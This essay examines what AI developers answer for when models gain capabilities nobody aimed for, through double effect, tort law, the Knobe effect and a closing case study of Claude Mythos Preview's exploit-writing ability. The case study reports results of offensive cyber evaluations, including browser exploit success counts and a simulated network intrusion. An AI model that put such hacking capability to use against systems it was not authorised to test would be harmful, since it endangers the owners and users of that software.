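# Foreseen and intended capabilities: what AI developers answer for in ethics, law and safety cases

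## Capabilities that developers aim for, foresee or fail to foresee

A capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is something the model can do when it, or the person using it, tries. Developers produce some capabilities on purpose, by choosing data, tasks and rewards that should lead to them. Others appear without anyone choosing them, and some of those are dangerous. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the company did not explicitly train its new model to break into software, and that the skill followed from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

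When a developer says it did not aim for a dangerous ability, that describes only its intention. The developer may still have expected the ability, or it may be that it should have. Whether it answers for less also depends on what answering for the ability means, since taking blame, paying a victim and having a duty to look for problems are different things.

### How training yields abilities that nobody listed

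A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. In traditional software, programmers write that function by hand, as Ramakrishnan (2026) explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. In a general-purpose AI model, the function consists of a vast array of numbers, called weights, that nobody writes. The weights start out more or less random. A learning algorithm feeds the model the first words of a sentence such as "The cat sat on a mat", compares the model's guess at the last word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months.

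This stage, pre-training, leaves a model that can only continue text. Developers then make it useful through post-training, in which they show it examples of good answers (fine-tuning) or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). Ramakrishnan writes that in early 2025 developers began to reveal a more powerful kind of reinforcement learning for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The model attempts each problem many times, and the algorithm strengthens the patterns of reasoning that led to correct results. Models trained this way began to write out long chains of intermediate reasoning without anyone showing them how, because doing so raised their success rate.

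Developers choose the architecture, the rewards and the data, and they can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. But they do not directly specify which abilities the resulting system will have. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the behaviour of such systems as "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed".

*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) explains how training can produce skills that it does not directly reward. Predicting the next word accurately requires understanding the words before it, so training that rewards only prediction also favours the skills that understanding requires. For example, to predict what a character will say when she does not know what another character has done, a system has to separate what happened from what she knows. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved about 95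 percent of 40 classic tests of tracking other people's beliefs, although nobody had directly rewarded that skill. Nolfi finds the same indirect acquisition in robots. Robots that experimenters selected only for their skill at foraging developed a way of signalling to one another, and a robotic hand became generally dexterous while learning to solve a Rubik's cube.

A model is less likely to acquire a skill as a side effect of training the more remote that skill is from the rewarded task, but Nolfi still finds the range of skills acquired this way surprising. The range is partly due to the quantity of training text and partly to prediction error being an unusually informative signal, since almost any real gain in understanding lowers it. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) presents a mathematical result that a model's performance on any one task it picks up from its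 prompt depends on the whole collection of other tasks in the pre-training data. This supports the idea that models acquire abilities in groups, though it does not identify which abilities a group will contain.

The overall prediction error of language models falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and size. Particular skills need not follow such a curve, and how well they can be forecast is disputed. A developer can therefore be confident that the next model will be better without knowing which skills will improve. Nolfi suggested an outer limit for learning from text, which is that text written by humans should not require abilities that humans lack. This limit does not apply to learning by trial and error, which is how AlphaZero, Nolfi's example, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Trial and error is now a large part of post-training.

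### From training choice to harm

A dangerous capability leads to harm in three steps: a training choice produces the capability, the capability is used, and the use causes harm. At each step, one can ask what the developer intended and what it foresaw, and the answers may differ.

Suppose a developer deliberately rewards a model for repairing faulty software. The developer also intends the model to learn to find flaws, since nobody can repair a flaw without finding it. The developer may not have intended the model to learn to turn a flaw into a working break-in, though an engineer who thought about it might well have expected this. Then a criminal uses the model to steal a hospital's records. The developer did not intend that use and may have forbidden it in the terms of service. But because the developer has millions of customers, it may still have been almost certain that someone would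 try. People at the company could have foreseen this kind of harm, though not which hospital would be affected or when.

What a developer intended or foresaw depends on the details of the case. A developer might deliberately train a model to break into systems, for customers who test their own defences, and so intend the capability without intending any crime. Or it might intend neither the capability nor the crime. Software skill is a dual-use capability, one that serves both good and bad ends, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as the general case, since systems that write functional code also help create malware. Sometimes no criminal is involved, and an agent, meaning a model that pursues a goal with tools and little supervision, takes the harmful step itself. Both what the model can do and what it tends to do then matter, and a developer may have foreseen one without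 the other.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, divides the chain of intention into five layers: the objective the system optimises for, its training, its deployment in a product, the user's prompts, and the care that people owe once the system is running. Developers control the first two, but another company often controls deployment. Hilbert looks at each layer for a person who made a deliberate choice, and concludes that the chain never breaks in current systems.

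Hilbert compares two dice to show what such a choice amounts to. The maker of a one-sided die knows which face will land up, while the maker of a fair six-sided die chose the odds but none of the individual rolls. If five sixes in a row would cause damage, the maker did not intend that streak but could have calculated its probability, about 0.01 percent, before the die left the factory. A language model resembles a die with an enormous number of sides.

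The comparison works well for choices and less well for capabilities. Somebody chose the reward, but may not have wanted or expected every ability it produced, and the maker of a language model cannot work out the odds by arithmetic. Hilbert allows for this by grading responsibility according to how specific the intention was and what the person knew or should have known. One of the article's cases shows why this grading is needed. Designers of an American health-care algorithm had it predict patients' past costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. They chose that target deliberately, but they did not intend the result, which skewed access to extra care against Black patients who were sicker than their White counterparts. The fact that they chose the target deliberately does not settle whether they should have foreseen that result.

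According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has relied on the user's control over the output and the developer's ability to foresee uses and harms. Courts can generally allocate responsibility for how a capability is used if either is strong. Agents weaken both, because the user no longer directs each step and the developer cannot easily predict the steps.

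Lawmakers can regulate AI models based on their capabilities alone. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two categories in the European Union's AI Act. The Act defines "high-risk" systems mainly by their intended uses and predictable misuses, in hiring or policing for example. It defines general-purpose models "with systemic risk" by their capabilities, regardless of intended use, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetical operations has the qualifying capabilities.

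### Four positions a capability can hold

A developer *aims for* a capability if they choose data, tasks or rewards in order to produce it. Similarly, a knife maker who grinds an edge aims for a blade that cuts. The same sharpness also lets the blade wound, but wounding is a use of the knife, and the maker does not intend a wound merely by intending the sharpness.

A capability is *foreseen and accepted* if the developer actually expected it, with some probability, and went ahead without aiming for it. Drug companies do this when they sell a medicine with a side effect that turned up in trials. *Operational Agency* (2026) draws the same comparison to argue that a company cannot call a side effect unforeseeable when its own clinical data predicted it. A developer can accept an effect while disliking it and spending money to reduce it. Foresight does not require certainty, so a developer that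 puts the chance of a dangerous skill at one in ten has foreseen it in this sense.

A capability is *foreseeable but not foreseen* if its developer did not expect it, but a reasonable developer with the same information would have treated it as a real possibility. Industrial hazards can be overlooked in the same way. Kierans and colleagues cite research on how Japan governed nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found a habit of "strategic overlooking" that let critical safety issues persist despite formal compliance. This case is borderline, because people who overlook something strategically may half know it is there.

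How much information to count is also contested. *Operational Agency* proposes treating developers as if they knew the risks that their training data reflect. Taken literally, that seems too strong. Text that covers much of the internet mentions nearly every risk anyone has thought of, so on this view almost every capability would count as foreseeable.

Finally, a capability is *not foreseeable* if no reasonable developer with the information available would have expected it. Van de Poel and Sand observe that we may be unable to know some risks of new technologies before they occur. Chlorofluorocarbons are a plausible example. Engineers introduced them around 1930 as safe refrigerants, and chemists worked out only in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer.

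Whether a capability counts as intended, foreseen or unforeseen depends on the developer and the date. Once one company's model has shown a skill, the next company can hardly say that nobody could have expected it. The answer also depends on how the capability is described. Developers of almost any recent model could have foreseen that it would get better at programming, but none could have foreseen that it would find a particular flaw in a particular browser. People who argue about whether a developer foresaw a capability may be describing it at different levels of detail, and they need to agree on one level before they can tell whether they disagree.

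### Three things "accountable" can mean

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to separate several senses of "responsible". In the least demanding sense, being responsible for an event means being one of its causes. Three further senses are relevant to what a developer answers for.

On Porter and colleagues' account, a person deserves blame for an outcome only if they caused it, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or a standard of care for others. The person need not have intended the outcome, though intention could still affect how much blame is fair. The foreseeability requirement is a problem for critics of AI developers. *Mele's Digital Zygote* sets out the common argument that developers are negligent when they fail to prevent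 foreseeable bad outcomes, but notes that the nature of neural networks seems to undermine the claim that these outcomes are foreseeable. Critics could instead blame developers for falling below accepted standards of training and evaluation, where such standards exist.

Another sense is owing compensation. This often depends on fault, as in negligence law, where the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused harm within the scope of that duty. But under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product may have to pay without having been careless. Compensation can even be owed without proof of causation. Hilbert notes that the American fund for vaccine injuries makes roughly 60 percent of its awards through settlements in which the government never finds that the vaccine caused the injury.

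The remaining sense concerns duties that apply before any harm occurs. A developer may have a duty to look for dangerous capabilities and manage them, even if no harm ever occurs. Porter and colleagues say such duties should be clearly stated, suited to the context, achievable, and compatible with the holder's other duties. A duty to predict every ability of a new model would probably be unachievable, but a duty to test for a short list of dangerous ones looks much easier to meet.

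A developer can be responsible in one sense but not in another. If its model turns out to have an unforeseeable ability, the developer may deserve no blame but still owe compensation under a strict liability rule and have a duty to keep watching for problems after release. The senses also affect each other. *The Food Warden*, a study of responsibility in synthetic biology, explains that failing in a forward-looking responsibility can count as the wrongdoing that later blame requires. A company that never tested its model might then deserve blame for the omission, even if it had no idea what the model could do. But Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of paying damages can discourage developers from investigating the risks they most need to understand.

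Five bodies of thought bear on effects that nobody aimed for. In ethics, philosophers have long debated whether causing a harm that one foresees but does not intend is easier to justify than causing the same harm on purpose. In tort law, courts decide when a careless person, or the maker of a defective product, must pay for an injury. Dual-use research rules, which developed mainly around work on dangerous germs, require scientists and their institutions to consider in advance what harmful results an experiment could produce. In frontier safety frameworks, AI companies set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries already use safety cases, which are structured arguments,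 backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

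## The moral difference between intending and foreseeing

The doctrine of double effect is the best-known ethical theory about unintended harm. According to the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The name refers to an act's two effects, one intended and the other foreseen but not wanted. Catholic theologians developed the doctrine, mostly to decide when killing is permissible, and secular philosophers took it up in the twentieth century.

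### The conditions of double effect

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argued in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article of his *Summa Theologica*, that self-defense can have two effects, saving one's own life and killing the attacker. He held that the act is lawful if the defender intends only to save their own life, but unlawful if they use more violence than necessary, even with a good intention.

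Later theologians turned this into a list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. A person may do something that they expect to have both a good and a bad effect if four things are true at once:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
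3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Many versions also include a duty of care. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* says that anyone who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. Michael Walzer, writing about war in 1977, argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm.

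In the traditional Catholic version of the doctrine of double effect, nobody may ever intend an innocent person's death. A weaker, secular version allows exceptions and holds only that a reason that justifies a harm as a side effect may not justify the same harm as a means.

Neither version excuses a harm merely because the person did not want it. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor intends only to relieve the pain. Foot (1967) makes the same point in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* with a real case of merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. She compares them with imaginary gravediggers who hand out the same oil to create work for themselves. Only the gravediggers intend the deaths, but Foot regards both groups as murderers. She thinks a defender of the doctrine can agree, because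 earning a living does not justify killing innocent people, whether or not the deaths are intended.

### Two bombers

Philosophers usually test the doctrine of double effect on a pair of bomber pilots. *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan, 2009) uses a version in which both pilots fight for a just cause and drop the same bombs on a military facility next to a children's hospital. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants the explosion to kill the children so that a frightened enemy will surrender. The death toll and the military result are the same in both cases. Many people still judge that only the tactical bomber may go ahead, and the doctrine offers an explanation.

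Elizabeth Anscombe, who did much to revive the doctrine among English-speaking philosophers, applied it in 1956 when she opposed Oxford University's plan to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. She objected because she held that he had chosen to kill civilians in Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a means of ending the war. She saw the doctrine mainly as an explanation of what nobody may do, not as a general permission to cause harm that one merely foresees.

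Foot pointed out that a death is more certain when someone aims at it than when they only foresee it. In her example, the driver of a runaway tram steers away from five people and towards one. If the one person finds a foothold and survives, the driver does not get out and kill him with a crowbar. But a judge who frames an innocent man to calm a mob needs the man to die, and will try again if the first attempt fails. Foot did not think this difference vindicated the doctrine, since it shows only that certainty matters. She came to prefer a different explanation, that our duty not to injure people is stronger than our duty to help them.

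In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) tried to explain what is wrong with the terror bomber's choice even when both bombers kill the same number of people. He argued that the terror bomber treats the children he kills as if they were available for his purposes, whereas the tactical bomber's plan would work just as well if the children were somewhere else. Quinn did not rule out every harm of the terror bomber's kind, but he required a larger benefit to justify one than to justify a harm like the tactical bomber's.

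### The case against the distinction

Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, called both kinds of effect intentional. An effect was directly intentional if the prospect of it helped move the person to act, and obliquely intentional if the person merely expected it. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick proposed that exact moral or legal discussion should treat every consequence as intended if the person foresaw it as certain or probable. He argued that people cannot escape responsibility for bad consequences they foresaw by saying they did not want them. Criminal courts, which have their own tests of intent, sometimes reach a similar result.

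Sidgwick's reason is persuasive as a claim about responsibility, because the poison merchants are responsible for the deaths. But we can accept this and still use separate words for intending and foreseeing, as Foot does. Anscombe replied in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) that Sidgwick's approach makes wrongdoing too easy to excuse. If the badness of an act depends on the consequences a person expected, someone who does a disgraceful thing can defend themselves by showing that they did not foresee how it would turn out. She held instead that people answer for the bad consequences of their bad actions whether or not they foresaw them.

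Judith Jarvis Thomson's objection does not depend on utilitarianism. Suppose a pilot asks us whether he may bomb the facility. In a passage that McMahan quotes, she writes that it would be odd to tell him that the answer depends on his intentions and that he should look inward to find out. On her view, it depends on what the bombs will do and what the war requires. T. M. Scanlon agrees that an agent's aims do not normally settle whether an act is permissible, but he thinks they help us judge how well the agent reasoned. On this view, the terror bomber deliberates badly, even if dropping the bombs would be permissible for someone else. Frances Kamm adds that the pilot's bad reason for bombing does not by itself give the children a right that he refrain.

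McMahan replies that a conscientious pilot has often not yet formed an intention when he asks what he may do, so he has none to examine. The terror bomber already has a plan, and we can sensibly tell him that he may not act on it. On Kamm's point about rights, McMahan takes up Quinn's suggestion that people have a stronger right against deliberate harm than against harm as a side effect.

He also argues that critics such as Kamm and Thomson rely on a similar distinction. In his example, a murderer is about to kill an innocent man, and you are permitted to stand aside because saving him would break several of your bones. Instead, you shoot the innocent man yourself so that surgeons can use his organs to save several other people. He would have died at the same time anyway, but shooting him still seems wrong. Anyone who agrees must accept that a fact about you, that you killed him rather than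 let him die, can matter even though he is no worse off. This weakens the objection that intention is merely a fact about the agent. It does not prove that intention matters, since the difference between killing and letting die might matter even if intention does not.

Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, doubts that comparing the two bombers is a fair test of whether intention matters morally. If both believe that bombing the facility and killing the children would help win the war equally, it is unclear why the terror bomber would choose to kill the children, and we may be condemning him for that gratuitous choice. If the bombers have different beliefs about what will win the war, they differ in more than their intentions.

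McMahan, who defends the relevance of intention, thought in 2009 that double effect had probably become a minority position among moral philosophers. A developer therefore cannot assume that not intending an outcome affects whether it was permissible to build or release a model. If Scanlon is right, the lack of intention matters only to how we judge the developer's reasoning.

### How narrowly an agent may describe an intention

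Defenders of the doctrine also have to explain which effects of an act count as intended. In a story that Foot retells, a fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave while floodwater rises behind him, and the explorers trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. They might say that they do not intend to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Foot finds this ridiculous, because being blown to pieces is much too close to dying. But she admits that it is hard to say how close an effect must be to what someone intends before it counts as intended too. Philosophers call this the closeness problem.

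The terror bomber can likewise argue that he does not strictly need the children to be dead, only for the enemy to believe that they are until the war ends. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that if we count as intended only what the agent strictly needs, the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive". Counting more as intended also causes trouble. Suppose that your only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower. Followers of Aquinas would say that you may use it intending only to stop him. But *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that if the terror bomber intends to kill because killing is how he makes people look dead, you may have to admit that you intend to kill because killing is how you stop the attacker.

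Quinn tried to solve this problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in a plan, and whether that involvement harms them. The terror bomber and the cave explorers both do this, even if they deny intending anyone's death. But so does a surgeon who performs a risky operation because it is the patient's only chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged.

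Developers can also describe their aims too narrowly. A company that rewards a model for taking control of test computers could say it wanted only high scores. But the model gets those scores by taking control of the computers, so the company intends that skill as a means, just as the explorers intend to blow the man up.

### Bratman's tests

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, describes intention by its role in a person's thinking and behaviour. On his account, someone who intends a result normally reasons about how to bring it about, rules out other plans that would prevent it, and keeps track of whether they are succeeding and adjusts what they do.

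In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman applies these tests to the two bombers. The terror bomber has to work out when the children will be in the building. If he considers a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate them, he has a reason to reject it, because it would spoil his plan. If the children move, he will change his target. The tactical bomber does none of this, although in the passage that Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces, he has worried about the children's deaths and decided that destroying the munitions plant outweighs them. So a person can take an effect into account without intending it.

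These tests help with some cases of closeness. The explorers have to reason about how to blow the man apart, so they intend at least that. The tests do not settle whether they also intend his death, because their plan does not require them to check that he is dead.

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) also argues that people can do something intentionally without strictly intending it. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both. If he hits one, he does so intentionally, because he was trying to and used his skill. But he intends neither, because it would be irrational to intend to hit both when he knows he can't, and he has no more reason to intend one hit than the other. It is not irrational, though, to try for each. The difference between intending a result and producing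 it intentionally affects how the public interprets a developer's denial.

### Two developers

Developer A and Developer B are imaginary companies. Developer A rewards its model for writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to take control of a system. It sells the model to organisations that test their own defences. Developer B trains its model to write and repair software. Its researchers think there is a 70 percent chance that the model will learn to write exploits as a by-product. Both models end up equally good at writing exploits, and each company expects some people to use its model to commit crimes.

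By Bratman's tests, A intends the capability. It reasons about which tasks will produce the skill, rejects data filters that would remove it, and retrains the model if the exploits do not work. B only foresees the capability. If its model could not write exploits, B would change nothing and might be relieved.

Double effect is about harm, and the harm here is the break-ins that criminals commit. If we go through the doctrine's conditions one at a time, we do not find that it condemns A and clears B.

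*The action is acceptable in itself.* Training a model to program is harmless in itself. Training one to write exploits for defenders is probably acceptable, since security testers have long written exploits by hand. Someone who thinks no company should build such a tool would reject A's project on this condition, without needing double effect.

*The developer does not intend the harm.* A intends the skill, but neither company intends the crimes. If every criminal lost interest in both models, neither company would try to win them back. A would fail this condition if it had built its model for a criminal gang.

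*The harm is not the means to the benefit.* A's customers learn about their weaknesses from tests they agreed to, and B's customers get better software. Neither benefit depends on anyone committing a crime.

So far the doctrine does not distinguish the two companies, because the capability leads to harm only if someone else chooses to misuse it. It is hard to argue that the skill is itself a harm, since defenders use it to find and fix flaws. If it were, A would intend a harm and B would not.

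*There is a proportionate reason.* B has to show that the benefits of a better programmer are large enough to justify the break-ins it expects. Its own revenue is not enough, just as it would not be for the poison merchants. Peter Cataldo, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists five considerations from the Catholic tradition: how bad the effect is, how much it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the duty to prevent it is. B can point out that a criminal has to act before anyone is hurt, and perhaps that criminals could use other models. But B may be the only party that can restrict the model before release.

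At first, the two companies do differ in how certain they can be that their model will have the skill. Suppose that a model with this skill would lead to 1,000 extra break-ins. Before training, B has to justify an expected 700. A has to justify nearly 1,000, because it will keep training until the skill appears, much as Foot's judge will keep trying until the innocent man is dead. Even someone who rejects double effect can accept this difference. But it disappears once B tests its finished model and finds the skill, because B then has to justify the same 1,000 break-ins when it decides whether to release the model.

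*The developer takes care to reduce the harm.* If B could get the same gains in programming without the exploits, it should. If not, it could refuse some requests, watch for misuse, or give the model first to people who maintain widely used software. The laws of war similarly require attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians and normally to give advance warning of attacks that may affect them. Walzer's requirement also applies, so B should be willing to lose some sales or delay its launch, and a safeguard that requires no such sacrifice may not be enough.

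A developer that says "we did not aim for it" has therefore addressed one of the five conditions. B has no defence under double effect if it takes no precautions, while A may have a good one if it sells only to careful customers.

### What people call intentional

Philosophers who defend double effect use "intend" for ends and means. Most other people seem to use "intentionally" more loosely. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read a story in which a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he does not care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Roughly half the participants read a version in which "help" replaced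 "harm".

The chairman's attitude is the same in both versions, but 82 percent of those who read about the harm said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 percent of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar gap among 42 people who read about a lieutenant sending soldiers into, or out of, the line of fire. Across both experiments, ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 averaged 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise.

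The result has held up well in Western samples. *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists two successful replications, including a large international project that found a somewhat stronger effect than the original. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. They found that 90.5 percent called the harm intentional, while 7.5 percent called the help intentional. The gap was about 11 percentage points wider among people in managerial jobs.

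Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*, Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017) found the opposite pattern in a Samoan village, where people called the help intentional more often than the harm, and a weaker trend in the same direction in Vanuatu. Their follow-up experiments suggested that the leader's perceived status might partly explain this. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh did not find the effect among 416 Iranian students who read various stories. Only 26 students read each story, but that should be enough to detect an effect as large as Knobe's.

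In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested whether people call the harm intentional only because they want to condemn the chairman. They asked 67 people to rank four statements, two of which blamed him. About 52 percent gave the top rank to the statement that he harmed the environment intentionally and deserved blame, while 21 percent preferred the statement that he deserved blame but did not harm it intentionally. The 52 percent could have condemned him without calling the harm intentional, so most of them probably meant it.

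This is a problem for double effect. If we call a harm intentional partly because we already disapprove of it, we cannot then use the label to explain why the act was wrong. Bratman's tests avoid this problem because we can apply them without deciding whether the effect is good or bad. The chairman did not intend the harm in Bratman's sense, since he would have done nothing to bring it about if the programme had turned out clean. He may still have harmed the environment intentionally in the ordinary sense.

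A developer can therefore correctly say that it did not intend a dangerous capability, and many listeners will still disagree. Even those who accept the denial may blame the developer. In the German sample, the 110 people who read about the harm and said it was not intentional gave the chairman an average blame score of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 6, against 5.3 from those who called it intentional. Because the chairman announces that he does not care, these figures may overstate the blame people would give a company that spent money on reducing the harm.

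### Blame for not knowing

Developer B at least asked what its training might produce. If it had never asked, and had released the model without any idea that it could write exploits, the capability would have been foreseeable but not foreseen. Double effect would then offer little guidance, because the doctrine concerns harms that a person expects.

Aquinas dealt with this kind of case immediately after self-defence. He wrote that chance events are not sins, because nobody wills them, but that a person who causes a death through lack of due care is guilty even if their occupation is lawful. W. K. Clifford gave a later example in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner doubts that his old ship is seaworthy, talks himself out of his doubts, and sincerely believes the ship is safe when he sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford held him guilty of their deaths, and added that he would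 have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived.

Holly Smith (1983), in *Culpable Ignorance*, divides such cases into an earlier failure to learn something and a later act done in ignorance. In her example, a doctor damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen, a mistake he would have known to avoid if he had read his medical journal. One can blame the doctor for not reading the journal, but it is harder to decide whether he also deserves blame for the injury, because he thought he was giving the best treatment.

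Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that people deserve this kind of blame less often than we suppose. On their view, people deserve blame for acting in ignorance only if they deserve blame for being ignorant. That requires an earlier failure, such as not reading the journal. But if the doctor did not realise that he ought to read it, blaming him for that requires a still earlier failure. The chain ends only at a moment when someone knowingly did wrong. Such moments may be uncommon and are hard for others to identify.

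William FitzPatrick and George Sher deny that a person must have knowingly done wrong to be blameworthy. FitzPatrick argues that ignorance is blameworthy if the person could reasonably have been expected to avoid it and failed to because of a vice such as arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity. Sher thinks that even simple forgetting can be blameworthy, as when someone forgets a dog in a hot car. Their view fits ordinary judgements better, but it could mean blaming people for failures they had no chance to notice.

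The two sides may disagree less about AI developers than about individuals. A company that skips a test for dangerous skills has usually discussed the test, and the person who cancels it to meet a launch date probably knows what it was for. Zimmerman and Rosen look for this kind of knowing choice. They would disagree with FitzPatrick and Sher about a team that never considered that its model might have such skills.

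## How to tell whether a capability was aimed at

Developer A and Developer B were easy to compare because the example stated what each wanted. Outsiders judging a real company usually have little more than the finished model and what the company publishes about it. They can still use Bratman's tests to decide what to look for, since someone who intends a result plans how to get it, rejects options that would prevent it and tries again if it does not appear.

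### Evidence of an aim

The most direct evidence is the list of tasks the developer rewarded, because a developer that rewards a skill is aiming for it, whatever it hopes customers will do with the model.

Training data is usually weaker evidence of what a developer aimed at. The public web contains security manuals and reports of old flaws, so these can end up in the data without the developer seeking them out. It would be stronger evidence if the developer had commissioned a large collection of worked examples of break-ins, or had given such text extra weight in training.

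Developers test for hacking skill both when they want it and when they fear it, so interpreting an internal target depends on how staff respond to the score. If a planning document makes a higher score a goal for the next model, and a team gets more computing power when the score stalls, the company is pursuing the skill. If high scores only lead to tighter safeguards, it probably isn't.

A developer can also aim for a skill by selection. Developers save versions of a model, called snapshots, during training. If they choose one because it is the best at hacking, they are aiming for hacking even if no training task rewarded it, just as a breeder who keeps the fastest dogs is breeding for speed.

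Marketing a skill doesn't prove that the company aimed at it, because a company can discover a skill by accident and then sell it. But once the skill earns money, the company has a reason to want more of it in the next model, so a denial that it aimed at the skill is less believable for that model than for the first.

Most of this evidence is private, and even someone who had all of it could struggle to tell whether a capability was aimed at if the company's stated goal was broad. Suppose the goal was to make the model "better at code". Many programming exercises for models come from fixes people made to public software, and some of those fixes closed security holes. A developer that trains a model on thousands of these exercises will reward some understanding of security flaws, although nobody decided to teach security. Other exercises might ask the model to show that a flaw is real before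 fixing it, which is closer to rewarding an attack.

This is the closeness problem again, and it is why the wording of a denial matters. A company that mixed a few hundred hacking exercises into 100,000 programming tasks could perhaps say that it did not optimise its model for hacking, but not that it left hacking out of the training. It is more useful to ask whether any reward depended on exploiting a flaw, how many such tasks there were, and why someone included them.

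### The Claude Mythos Preview case

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it decided not to release to the public. Carlini and colleagues reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

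A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, which Firefox's developer, Mozilla, then fixed. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn those flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

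According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, almost every successful run in its formal version of the test relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 successes were not 181 different feats. The test also left out some of the browser's normal defences. Even with those two flaws removed, though, Mythos Preview did better than earlier models.

British government testers also found a jump. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The result does not show where this skill came from, and because the simulated network had no active defenders, it also does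 not show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's statement that it "did not explicitly train" the model to break into software. Carlini and colleagues also wrote that the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws made it better at exploiting them. Both skills require understanding how a program can fail, but the Firefox results complicate this claim, because Opus 4.6 was already good at finding and fixing flaws when it could hardly exploit any. A model can therefore have the first skill without much of the second, at least for a while.

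Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of companies and open-source developers that maintain important software, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic restricted access largely because of the model's hacking ability, and noted in the system card that its policy on catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required it to do so. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but warn that attackers could gain first if developers release them carelessly. The fact that Anthropic found a use for the skill in Glasswing does not show that it set out to produce it.

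### Was the training more targeted than Anthropic said?

A rival explanation, from outside the company and without inside information, is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. Such tasks suit this kind of training very well. Checking whether a break-in worked is much easier than carrying one out, so a computer can grade the attempts, and there is plenty of public software to practise on. Anthropic already had the equipment for training models on long programming tasks, and its safety testers had built hacking tests that others could have turned into exercises.

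The pattern of results also made people suspect that Mythos Preview had been deliberately trained to hack. Its hacking scores rose more sharply than most of its other scores. Larger models trained on more data tend to improve moderately across many skills, whereas reinforcement learning on a chosen kind of task can produce a sudden rise in one skill.

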